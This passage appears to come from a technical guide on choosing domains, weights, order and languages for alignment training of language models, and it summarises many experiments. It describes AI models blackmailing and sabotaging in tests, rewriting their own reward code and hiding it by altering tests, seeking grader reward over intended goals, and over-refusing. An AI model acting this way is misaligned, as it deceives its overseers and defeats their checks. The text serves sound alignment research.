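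Some evidence favors broader training. FLAN's performance was still improving when its researchers added a seventh cluster of tasks, and Anthropic's agents behaved better after training with tool definitions they never needed. But variety can also strengthen unwanted habits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical account of why traits spread during RL, predicts that for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, including working out what earns reward. A model that guesses what each grader will reward can do well in 40 domains without learning the intended value in any of them.

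### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

The largest published test of teaching general traits comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (openness to correction and shutdown). They combined these with 12 domains, mostly topics such as health, law, education and engineering.

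For each conversation, a language model wrote a realistic situation from a description of one trait and one domain. The same trait can require very different actions across domains. For example, planning for what might go wrong could mean helping someone come off a medicine safely, or installing a risky firmware update in stages. The situations involved competing values, conflicting interests, hostile framing or uncertain facts, so that neither ordinary helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be good enough. Each situation came with its own criteria for grading the response.

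The researchers then trained a model with RL on a mix of 5% trait conversations and 95% standard data. They trained a baseline model from the same starting point with the same amount of compute, but only on standard data. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the model trained on the mix scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406.

The more important test used 53 evaluations from outside the trait dataset, covering deception, cheating on coding tasks, health advice and other conduct. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three regressions were statistically significant. The paper doesn't name the three regressions, so a developer can't tell whether they matter.

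Sixteen of the evaluations used real user data, and the average gain on those was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37. The 3.6-point gain is probably a better guide to what users would notice. The trained model also scored 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test. Better values can't easily explain that, so the two runs may have differed in other ways.

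Training on the trait data also lowered the rate of deceptive tool use, from 91.3% to 67.8%, although the researchers had not rewarded good conduct during tool use. A model that still deceives people in about two-thirds of such tests needs training on tool use itself.

*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) is an outside replication that trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps on data the two researchers wrote themselves. It reproduced the main results, including better behavior in held-out domains and on general alignment tests. Two newer open models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough to teach these models much, and that the models had less room to improve. A developer with a strong model may therefore need better examples rather than more domains.

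### One domain, and the same conversations with a different reward

To find out whether one domain would be enough, Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced the 5% of trait data with only health conversations, again rewarding beneficial behavior. Compared with the baseline, the resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, and got significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. On coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. They write that this result initially surprised them and partly inspired the project.

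The averages don't show whether one domain is as good as twelve, because they cover different sets of evaluations for the two runs. The impossible coding tasks allow a rough comparison. On those tasks, the twelve-domain model scored 0.364 against 0.145 for its baseline, counting only tasks that neither model refused. Refusals were rare on this test, so the health data alone seems to have worked about as well as all twelve domains.

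In another run, a model trained without the health and science domains still improved on tests of health and mental health about as much as the model trained on all twelve domains. Familiarity with medical conversations therefore can't explain the gains in health.

These results fit the earlier evidence that behavior transfers easily between topics, and they extend it to good behavior in a large commercial model. They don't show that a single task or format is enough, because health conversations can include advice, explanations and summaries, and the other 95% of the training data gave the model practice at many kinds of work.

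In the most informative run for choosing examples, the researchers kept all the trait conversations but graded the model for general helpfulness and following instructions instead of beneficial traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests of alignment and health, while the model graded for traits improved significantly on seven. Covering twelve domains therefore produced no significant improvement on these tests unless the grader also rewarded the traits.

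### How much of the gain is refusal

A model can look better on many alignment tests by refusing more often. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals rose most on a test of users' emotional dependence on the model, from 7% to 40%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing scores only on questions that both models had answered. The trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, seven of the 20 measured the trained traits directly. Averaging the published figures for the other 13 gives a gain of about 0.06. Refusals therefore don't explain the whole improvement, but the gain on new kinds of tests is smaller than the headline figure.

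For some behaviors, almost no gain remained when only questions that both models answered were counted. Scores for avoiding deception in written reasoning changed by −0.003, and scores for avoiding scheming by +0.002. Refusals had risen by 6 points on the deception test and 10 points on the scheming test, which probably accounts for most of the improvement there. A developer who copies this method should measure refusals of ordinary requests alongside every alignment score.

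### Near-copies of the test, and answers that give reasons

Anthropic's experiments on blackmail and sabotage by AI agents show how much the content of an answer matters within a single domain. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. Kutasov and colleagues first generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts, excluding any in which the AI took the unethical option, but this reduced misbehavior only to 15%.

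They then changed how they produced the answers by adding instructions to the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training so that the model would learn to answer this way without them. The action was usually the same as before, but the new answers were more likely to discuss why it was right. In one, an AI can falsify performance data to avoid losing out to a rival system. It concludes that the comparison is unfair but that changing the data would still be dishonest, and plans to object through proper channels.

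The table gives the misbehavior rate after training on each version and on the advice dataset described earlier, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model has no tools.

| Training data | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good actions only | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
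| Advice on dilemmas, without the final rewrite | 19% |
| Advice on dilemmas, full process, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data performed as well as the largest set of near-copies with 1/28 of the tokens. It also produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit, which matters more because the audit covers situations unlike either dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

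Kutasov and colleagues found that rewriting the training answers reduced misbehavior more than any other step they tested. To make the advice data, they split Claude's constitution into sections and had Claude write a dilemma for each, improve the prompt and draft an answer. Claude then reread the exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. Skipping the rewrite raised misbehavior from 1% to 19%, barely better than no training. Skipping the step that improved the prompts raised it only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. The domain and format were the same in both cases, so a well-chosen domain helped little without good answers.

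Anthropic describes the rewriting step only for the advice data, so part of the 28-fold saving over near-copies may come from better answers and not from a better domain. The experiments also don't prove that the reasons caused the improvement, because the added instructions changed which values the answers expressed as well as how much they explained. A cleaner test would train on the best answers with and without their explanations, keeping the decisions the same.

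### Documents and stories about good behavior

Chats have limited room for explaining a principle. With SDF, a document can discuss it at length, and a story can narrate what a character considers before acting. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fiction about AIs that behave well. The stories did not involve blackmail or imitate the tests, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. (The starting rate is higher than in the table because these experiments began from a base model and measured only blackmail.)

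Adding about 12,000 stories to the constitutional documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. Many of these stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether that theme matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work as well.

They also turned the documents into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and the model answers with the same information. The documents taught facts about the constitution better than the chats did, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Documents therefore seem most useful for teaching a model its principles, with chats to show it how to apply them. The benefits lasted through later RL on harmlessness tasks.

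OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result from a similar method. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. At this stage, the researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing good actions, and a second copy on the same number about AIs choosing bad ones. A third copy received none of these documents. All three then went through RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

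On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the good-AI copy first and the bad-AI copy last. In more realistic chat tests, the good and bad documents had similar effects on most measures, and both copies did at least as well as the copy with no documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the bad-AI copy did best. In tests of agents, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly.

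The two companies' experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Anthropic's documents described the character that the model would later play, and chat training followed. OpenAI's documents described various AIs, and no later training taught the model to identify with the good ones. OpenAI's researchers also suggest that 340 million tokens may not have been enough, but this explanation is less convincing because Anthropic saw improvements with only 14 million tokens of stories. Until someone tests these differences one at a time, a developer should use documents to support examples of good conduct, not to replace them.

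### Why narrow data might have wide effects

Many of these researchers explain broad transfer with the persona hypothesis. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters. Fine-tuning then makes one of them, the assistant, the default and adjusts its traits. If a fine-tuning example changes the character, behavior should change wherever that character appears, including in domains the fine-tuning data never covered. Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic call this the persona selection model, and OpenAI's trait experiments draw on the same idea.

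A calculation shows why some examples might change the character more than others. Suppose a model's behavior so far is compatible with two characters, one principled and one that only wants to please. If training worked like updating a belief about which character is present, each example would change the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability that the principled character gives this answer / probability that the pleaser does).

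On an ordinary request, the principled character might give the good answer 95% of the time and the pleaser 90%. Ten such examples multiply the odds in favor of the principled character by only about 1.7. On a dilemma where honesty will disappoint the user, the figures might be 90% and 30%, and ten examples multiply the odds by about 59,000. The probabilities are invented, and fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the calculation suggests that the best examples are those in which a model with the wrong values would answer differently.

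This would explain several of the results. An agent that ignores a chance to blackmail someone might have good values or might not have noticed the chance, and it is easier to tell which if the agent explains its refusal. Grading the trait conversations for general helpfulness would also fail to separate the two characters, since the pleaser is helpful too.

The hypothesis also predicts that a well-established character should be hard to change. Jagadeesh and colleagues prompted a baseline model and a trait-trained model to give bad medical guidance. The baseline's average score on five health and mental health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that asked for careful guidance, so the training had not simply made the model ignore prompts.

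The researchers also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The trait-trained model lost 0.07 to 0.16 points on three alignment tests outside health, while a model that had not yet had any RL lost 0.27 to 0.46. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't separate the effect of the traits from that of RL in general.

### What counts against the persona hypothesis

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. This suggests that no single character controls behavior everywhere, since training such a character in one context should change behavior in all of them. Lindsey's statement is a general judgment with less detail than a controlled experiment, but it deserves considerable weight because Anthropic also produced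 some of the best positive results, and the statement was written seven months after them.

Correcting misalignment in one format can also leave it in place in others. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that fine-tuning to correct a misaligned model failed to generalize beyond settings that resembled chat. A model might have different characters for chat and for agent work. A developer would then have to train both, and the hypothesis would no longer justify using only a few domains.

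A model can also learn about a character without fully adopting it. After training on the constitution, Anthropic's models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Another prediction is that good traits rise and fall together. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this across 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment evaluations. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107, or 0.063 after they removed the effect of general ability. A single factor accounted for 28% of the variation, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance. The models seem to share some general tendency toward good behavior, but most of the variation comes from something else.

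Developers can't count on training a model on one good value to instill the others, and it can even make other behavior worse. Arora and colleagues built a dataset for each of several values by searching existing preference data for pairs in which only one response expressed the value, then trained models to prefer that response. Training on creativity made models refuse fewer harmful requests. Refusals rose after training on empathy, honesty, legality or privacy, and some related values appeared together, such as fairness after training on justice.

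The same experiments show that a value can carry over only weakly to new prompts. The researchers had the models write about political issues and counted how often the trained value appeared. In the three models that had already been through full instruction training, the average rose from about 3% to about 4%. A system prompt asking for the value raised it to between 16% and 54% without any training. The amount of data didn't predict success. With both training and a system prompt, justice appeared in about half of all responses after 3,590 training pairs, while curiosity appeared in 14% after 15,758. These figures are probably lower than a cleaner test would find, because the labels were noisy for some values, including curiosity, and an essay on cryptocurrency may not call for every value.

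The persona hypothesis can help researchers choose data only if it predicts side effects before training. Refusals may have dropped because creative characters in fiction often break rules, but the hypothesis could explain any side effect afterwards. To test it fairly, researchers would describe the character that a dataset suggests, write down which traits should rise or fall, and only then train the model. The results so far give little reason to expect very accurate predictions, since correlations between traits in people predicted side effects only weakly in the experiments by Hunter and colleagues.

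### Choosing a number

No published experiment gives a general minimum number of domains. The evidence favors starting with a few topics, because one topic produced wide gains at OpenAI. It also favors covering every task and format where a pilot shows poor transfer. The effort saved by using fewer topics is better used on difficult situations and on rewriting the answers until they apply the intended principle well. Situations with severe consequences belong in the data even if transfer looks good, since a small drop in performance there could do serious damage.

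A developer can measure whether more domains would help by, for example, dividing 4,000 examples among one, three or nine domains. The total stays fixed so that the effect of variety isn't confused with the effect of more data. Each version should have two forms, one with answers that only do the right thing and one with answers that also explain it. Running each form three times, with a different random choice of domains each time, takes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 training runs.

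If training on nine domains beats training on three by more than repeated runs differ from each other, the developer should keep adding domains. If the explanations make a larger difference than the number of domains, the developer should spend the next part of the budget on better answers. The developer should score every run on the same held-out domains, including some agent tasks. They should also count refusals of ordinary requests, because otherwise a model that has only become more cautious could look like one that has learned a general principle.

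## Setting the order, weights and length of training

After choosing the domains and examples, a developer still has to decide how much weight to give each domain, what the model learns first, and when to stop training. Poor settings can waste a careful selection. For example, if examples of a bank agent make up only 1% of the training data, they may have almost no influence on the finished model.

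### Weighting by traffic or by the worst domain

The simplest weight for a domain is its share of traffic. Training then minimizes the average loss per request, where the loss measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. The alternative is to minimize the loss in whichever domain is doing worst. Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, call this group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. If L_g(θ) is the average loss in domain g for a model with parameters θ, the objective is

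minimize over θ: ( max over g of L_g(θ) ).

This is the covering radius applied to losses instead of distances. The algorithm gives every domain a weight. In each round, it multiplies each weight by exp(η × L_g), where L_g is the domain's loss and η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Then it updates the model using the new weights. With two equally weighted domains, losses of 0.2 and 0.8 and a step size of 1, the weights move to 35% and 65% after one update.

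Suppose a model has one adjustable setting, c, the fraction of the time it asks for confirmation before following an instruction. Everyday chat makes up 95% of traffic and goes best when the model never asks, so its loss is c². Paying invoices makes up the other 5% and goes best when the model always asks, so its loss is (1 − c)².

| Objective | c | Chat loss | Payment loss | Average by traffic |
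|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic weights | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Worst domain | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Weighting domains by traffic produces a model that almost never checks before sending money. Group DRO fixes this but makes the average loss five times as high. Using it here also implicitly treats a payment error as 19 times as serious as a chat error, because multiplying the traffic weight of payments by 19 would give the same result. A developer who can estimate the damage directly should set the weights from that estimate, and keep group DRO for cases where nobody knows how serious the failures are.

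A real model can learn to ask about payments and not about recipes, so the conflict between domains is usually milder than in this example. But this flexibility can also make reweighting ineffective. Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks could fit the training examples of every group almost perfectly. The losses then all approached zero, so reweighting them achieved little, even though the networks still failed on new examples from the rare groups. Group DRO helped only with strong regularization (a penalty that keeps the network from fitting its data too closely) or early stopping. With these, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. A developer who uses group DRO should therefore calculate the weights from examples in each domain that the model has not trained on.

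### Subtracting the loss that training can't remove

Group DRO also goes wrong when one domain is harder than the others. Suppose that payment instructions are often ambiguous and add 0.5 to the payment loss whatever the model does. The worst-domain objective then sets c to 0.75 instead of 0.50. This lowers the payment loss from 0.75 to 0.56 but raises the chat loss from 0.25 to 0.56, so chat gets worse because of payment errors that training can't prevent. Subtracting the unavoidable 0.5 from the payment loss before comparing the domains brings c back to 0.50.

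Xie and colleagues at Google and Stanford use this correction in *DoReMi* (2023), a method for weighting the sources of pretraining text, such as Wikipedia, books and code. It has three stages:

1. Train a small reference model with ordinary weights.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, replacing each source's loss with its excess over the reference model's loss, and record the average weights.
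3. Train the large model on data sampled with those weights.

The small models had 280 million parameters and the large one had 8 billion. On the Pile, a public collection of text, the new weights raised average accuracy on later tasks by 6.5 percentage points, and the large model needed 2.6 times fewer steps to reach the accuracy it had with the ordinary mixture. It also predicted text better in every source, including those given less weight, so giving a domain less data need not worsen performance on it if the model can learn the same things from other domains.

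For alignment, the method would need a different measure of loss, because a model can assign a high probability to every word of a good answer except the one that decides whether it sends the money. A developer could keep the three stages but compare grades for the models' conduct instead of loss, using the best small model trained on each domain alone as the reference for that domain.

### Data that can't separate two goals

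A model can learn the wrong goal even from well-weighted data if two goals lead to the same behavior throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent trained on many different levels generated by a program, but the coin was always at the far right.

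The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its developer didn't intend. The training reward couldn't have corrected the agent, because running right and getting the coin had always earned the same amount.

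Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common. The thousands of layouts had not helped because none of them separated the two goals. For a language model, the equivalent of a moved coin is a situation where pleasing the user and being honest require different answers. But the 2% figure comes from one game, so we can't use it to estimate how many such examples a language model needs.

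### Choosing environments by regret

A developer often won't know which situations separate the intended goal from a wrong one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, let the training process look for them. They measure an agent's regret on each level:

regret = best achievable reward − the agent's average reward.

Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over all levels. The alternative, minimax regret, minimizes the largest regret on any level.

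Suppose that one level in 1,000 has the coin in an unusual place, ignoring it there loses the agent 1 point, and training stops when the agent is within 0.01 points of the best possible average. An agent that always runs right loses only 0.001 points on average, so ordinary training may stop there. But its regret on the unusual level is 1, so training that continues until the largest regret is below 0.01 can't. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also prove that maximizing the worst-case reward doesn't protect against goal misgeneralization. If the coin is unreachable on one level, every agent scores zero there, so the worst case is the same for all of them and can't favor the right goal. Regret subtracts the agent's score from the best possible score, so it is also zero on that level, and training can ignore it. DoReMi subtracts a reference model's loss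 for the same reason.

Practical methods only approximate minimax regret. They generate levels, estimate the regret on each, and replay the levels with the highest estimates more often. Some also slightly edit those levels to find harder ones. If replay raises the share of unusual levels from 0.1% to 20%, the agent practices on them 200 times as often, without anyone having to identify them beforehand.

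The researchers tested these methods in three kinds of grid world. In two of them, a mouse looks for cheese, which is usually in a corner or on a dish. In the third, an agent collects keys to open chests. Training on randomly drawn levels led to goal misgeneralization when the levels that separated the goals were rare. The regret-based methods were more robust, but they didn't always find a policy with the lowest possible maximum regret.

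Regret is harder to estimate for language models. A program can generate a million mazes and calculate the best route through each, but nobody can calculate the best reply to a man who wants to hide a diagnosis from his mother. A developer could estimate regret by sampling eight replies and subtracting their average grade from the highest. If the best reply scores 0.9 and the average is 0.5, the estimated regret is 0.4, and the model should practice that situation more. But if the model never finds a good reply, all eight get low scores, and the estimate is close to zero even though the model needs the most training there. Including a carefully written reply among the eight would fix that. If the grader is careless, random differences in its scores make the estimate too high.

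The method also relies on a reward that reflects the intended goal. If the grader scores flattery highest, a flattering model has zero regret in every situation, and the search will find nothing to correct.

### What to teach first

Curriculum learning traditionally orders examples from easy to hard, so that early lessons make later ones easier. For alignment, the order also matters because RL can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows at least occasionally. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a population. In its simplest form,

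change in a trait's frequency ∝ covariance of the trait with reward.

If a trait appears in a share p of the model's answers, and those answers earn g more reward on average than the others, the covariance between the trait and the reward is g × p × (1 − p). At the same g, training reinforces a trait that appears in 30% of answers about 21 times as strongly as one that appears in 1%, and it doesn't reinforce a trait that never appears.

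The paper tests this on a very small policy, a table giving the probability of each action for each prompt. The trait didn't affect the reward, but it still became more common when better actions tended to have it and less common when they tended to lack it. A trait that no action displayed couldn't change in frequency. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the research group Geodesic studies similar "rich-get-richer" effects and argues for paying attention to a model's alignment before heavy RL begins.

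This favors putting demonstrations, and any documents about good conduct, before RL, but that order doesn't guarantee the conduct will last. If honest answers earn less reward than flattering ones, g is negative, and a model that starts honest 30% of the time will lose its honesty faster than one that starts at 1%.

An early experiment showed that training on a sequence of tasks that reward misconduct can lead a model to more serious misconduct it wasn't trained on. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained a model with RL on a series of tasks that it could cheat on. In the first, it earned reward by agreeing with a user's politics. Later tasks rewarded more serious misconduct, such as changing a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that calculated its own reward, a situation it had never trained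 on. It rewrote the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered tests to conceal the change. A model that hadn't been through the sequence never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials.

Denison and colleagues then trained the model not to cheat on the early tasks. Reward tampering became less common but didn't disappear. Adding ordinary harmlessness training to the sequence didn't prevent it either. The model was an early one and the rate was only about 0.14%, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It also doesn't show whether the order mattered, since the same tasks in a mixed order might have produced the same behavior. Still, a developer who finds that a model has learned to flatter shouldn't assume that correcting the flattery will also correct any other behavior that developed from it.

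Good conduct can be just as persistent. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used 144 agent tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests were legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without naming the new dose. A Qwen model guessed 1,500 mg before DPO on safety, and asked the user for the dose afterward.

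Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety and then on helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only).

Persistence averaged 84% at both of the training strengths that Plaut tried, with individual results between 64% and 105%. For example, a model would have a persistence of 84% if it scored 2.34 out of 3 for safety after both helpfulness and safety training, compared with 1.5 after helpfulness training alone and 2.5 after safety training alone. Plaut tested the models on tasks left out of training, using a different AI grader from the one that had produced their training data.

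When helpfulness training came first, only 4% to 11% of its gains survived safety training. In either order, the models ended up fairly close to where safety training alone would have left them, so these results don't show that safety should come first. In this experiment, the content of the safety data mattered more than when it was used. Plaut also couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

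Neither order produced a model that was both safe and helpful, nor did training on both at once. Across all the training setups, changes in safety and helpfulness were negatively correlated (R² = 0.77). The data had far fewer usable pairs for training on both qualities together, though it did include agents that looked up the missing information and then finished the job. A developer who wants that behavior probably needs more examples of it, and can't expect to get it by alternating between cautious and obliging examples.

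These experiments don't show which order is best. A reasonable default is to teach the desired behavior by demonstration first, mix some alignment tasks into every later stage, and test again after the last stage.

### When to stop

Longer training can change how far behavior spreads, even after the model has learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training on insecure code. They tested how well each copy had learned to write such code and whether it had become more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code.

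Across the seven training runs that produced emergent misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment rose significantly. In one run, the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 93% after eight steps, or about 1,000 examples, and its alignment then fell sharply. In one run of Qwen3-235B, however, avoiding misalignment meant stopping at 75% of the task.

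OpenAI doesn't give outside users access to checkpoints of GPT-4o, so the researchers lowered its learning rate to 3% of the usual value. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance. When they trained models on medical data, stopping early kept the models from becoming generally untruthful in 67% of cases. Misalignment was harder to separate from the medical task, possibly because bad medical advice is already close to lying.

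However, finding no significant increase in misalignment does not rule it out. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the copy trained on secure code, but the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained one. Stopping early seems to have hidden the problem in Qwen instead of preventing it.

If wanted transfer follows the same timing, the advice for a developer is reversed, because stopping as soon as the model performs well in the trained domains would lose most of the benefit elsewhere. Mukherjee and colleagues' fitted lines give some support to this, since the last few points of improvement in a trained domain can go with a larger improvement outside it. There is also a precedent in grokking, in which a small network fits its training examples early and learns the general rule only much later.

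But good behavior may not arrive late in training, because an aligned model already has many good habits. Askin and colleagues needed only a little data to restore them in models they had misaligned. A truly new habit, such as one an agent needs for handling money, may take longer to learn. Extra training also gives side effects, such as refusing harmless requests, more time to grow.

A developer can work out when to stop training with little extra effort by saving ten checkpoints from a run and plotting three measures: how well the model behaves in the trained domains, how well it behaves in a few untrained ones, and how often it refuses ordinary requests. If behavior in the untrained domains is still improving after behavior in the trained domains has leveled off, training should continue, provided that refusals stay low. The untrained domains used for this decision must be separate from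 those reserved for the final test.

### Why variety can favor reward-seeking

The strongest argument against training on many domains is a prediction by Apollo Research, with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They predict that more varied RL at fixed compute favors general strategies, such as working out what the grader will reward. A model that does this may behave perfectly in training but badly wherever it thinks nobody is grading or the grader wants something harmful.

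*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a toy model of the same process, shows how variety could have this effect. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on skills specific to that task. If p is the share that involve reasoning about reward, then

expected reward = p × (reward when reasoning about reward) + (1 − p) × (reward otherwise).

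Training raises p as long as the first kind of attempt earns more reward. As the model gets better at the task, that advantage shrinks and p stops rising. The outcome depends on whether p or the model's skill at the task increases faster.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training updates. In a single environment, the task skill gets all 1,000. If the updates are spread evenly over 50 environments, each task skill gets only 20 if nothing transfers between them. A habit of reasoning about reward that transfers perfectly still gets 1,000, and one that transfers half as well gets the equivalent of 20 × (1 + 49 × 0.5) = 510. Adding environments therefore reduces training on each task skill much more than training on the general habit. In the toy model, even reward-seeking that is very rare at the start takes over given enough environments, though the rarer it is, the more environments are needed.

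The argument depends on reward-seeking having an advantage, either because it earns more reward from the start or because the model gets better at it faster. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task in one way doesn't help with doing it the other way, which its author considers unrealistic. Reward-seeking also isn't the only thing that transfers. One reader pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments, and the same could be true of honesty, or of checking before an irreversible action, if every environment rewards them.

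The prediction about variety still needs a direct test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of the model o3 from different stages of RL and taught them that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. The blogger vigji repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3, before and after RL on tasks with checkable answers, and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Both experiments compared less RL with more RL, not narrow RL with varied RL.

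A developer can still use varied domains, but must design the rewards so that guessing what the grader will reward earns no more than behaving as intended. By the covariance formula, the intended trait has to go with higher reward in each environment, which is why OpenAI's varied conversations achieved little when the grader scored only general helpfulness. Any environment where a trick earns more than honest work trains against the trait, and the effect may spread to all the other environments. Before adding a domain, the developer should therefore try to cheat in it, and leave it out until the obvious tricks no longer earn extra reward.

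Grading only the result encourages such tricks. Readers discussing *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* suggest rewarding a good outcome only if the model reached it by acceptable means, or scoring all of its written reasoning against a constitution. Grading actions this way seems sensible. Grading the reasoning is riskier, because Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalized for writing about cheating could learn to cheat without writing about it.

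The training data also needs situations in which the answer a grader seems likely to reward differs from the right answer, and only the right answer earns reward. For example, a task's instructions might hint that the grader checks only whether a report looks complete, when it actually checks whether the agent admitted that two of the figures were missing.

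## Choosing languages and cultures

A developer should choose the languages and the cultures in the training data separately, because they affect what the data should contain in different ways. A model that refuses to help forge a prescription in English should also refuse in Latvian, since only the words have changed. But when a family asks how much to tell a sick grandmother about her illness, the best answer may differ between two households that speak the same language but come from different cultures. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) use a language as a stand-in for its dominant culture, but they acknowledge that people speak French in both France and Senegal, and that some Egyptians may give their opinions online in English.

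### Teaching refusal in twelve languages

Ordinary safety training works much better in some languages than in others. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) found in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* that the standard Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 0.6% of harmful requests in English and 34.6% in Latvian.

To see which training languages would close such gaps, they took 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models that no longer refused harmful requests and taught them to refuse again, using DPO on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. The requests covered 14 kinds of harm, from fraud to hate speech, and AI models wrote them directly in each of twelve European languages. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers across all twelve languages.

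| Training data | Examples | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.38 | 67.93 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52 | 5.12 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20 | 2.89 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13 | 2.01 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 3.52 | 0.47 |

High-resource languages are those with plenty of digital text, here English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

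The larger model did best when trained on all twelve languages. After English-only training, it gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on the full set. But the full set also had twelve times as many examples, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra languages. A fairer test would divide the same 2,889 examples among the twelve languages, about 240 each. The sets with and without English differ in size by only 8%, yet leaving out English more than quadrupled the larger model's rate of harmful answers, so the English examples seem to matter more than their number suggests.

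The smaller model doesn't fit this pattern. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the full set gave the lowest rates for both models, but in their figures, the smaller model did worse on it than on any of the other three sets. English-only training may have done well partly because the smaller model stopped answering in the user's language. Its share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The larger model almost always answered in the user's language. The test would count a refusal in English as safe, but a user who reads only Slovak wouldn't understand it, so developers should check the language of each answer as well as its safety.

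Both models had also learned to refuse before someone removed that behavior. The training may have restored it, as with the misaligned models that Askin and colleagues repaired. Teaching a new behavior could require training in more languages.

### Training in one language at a time

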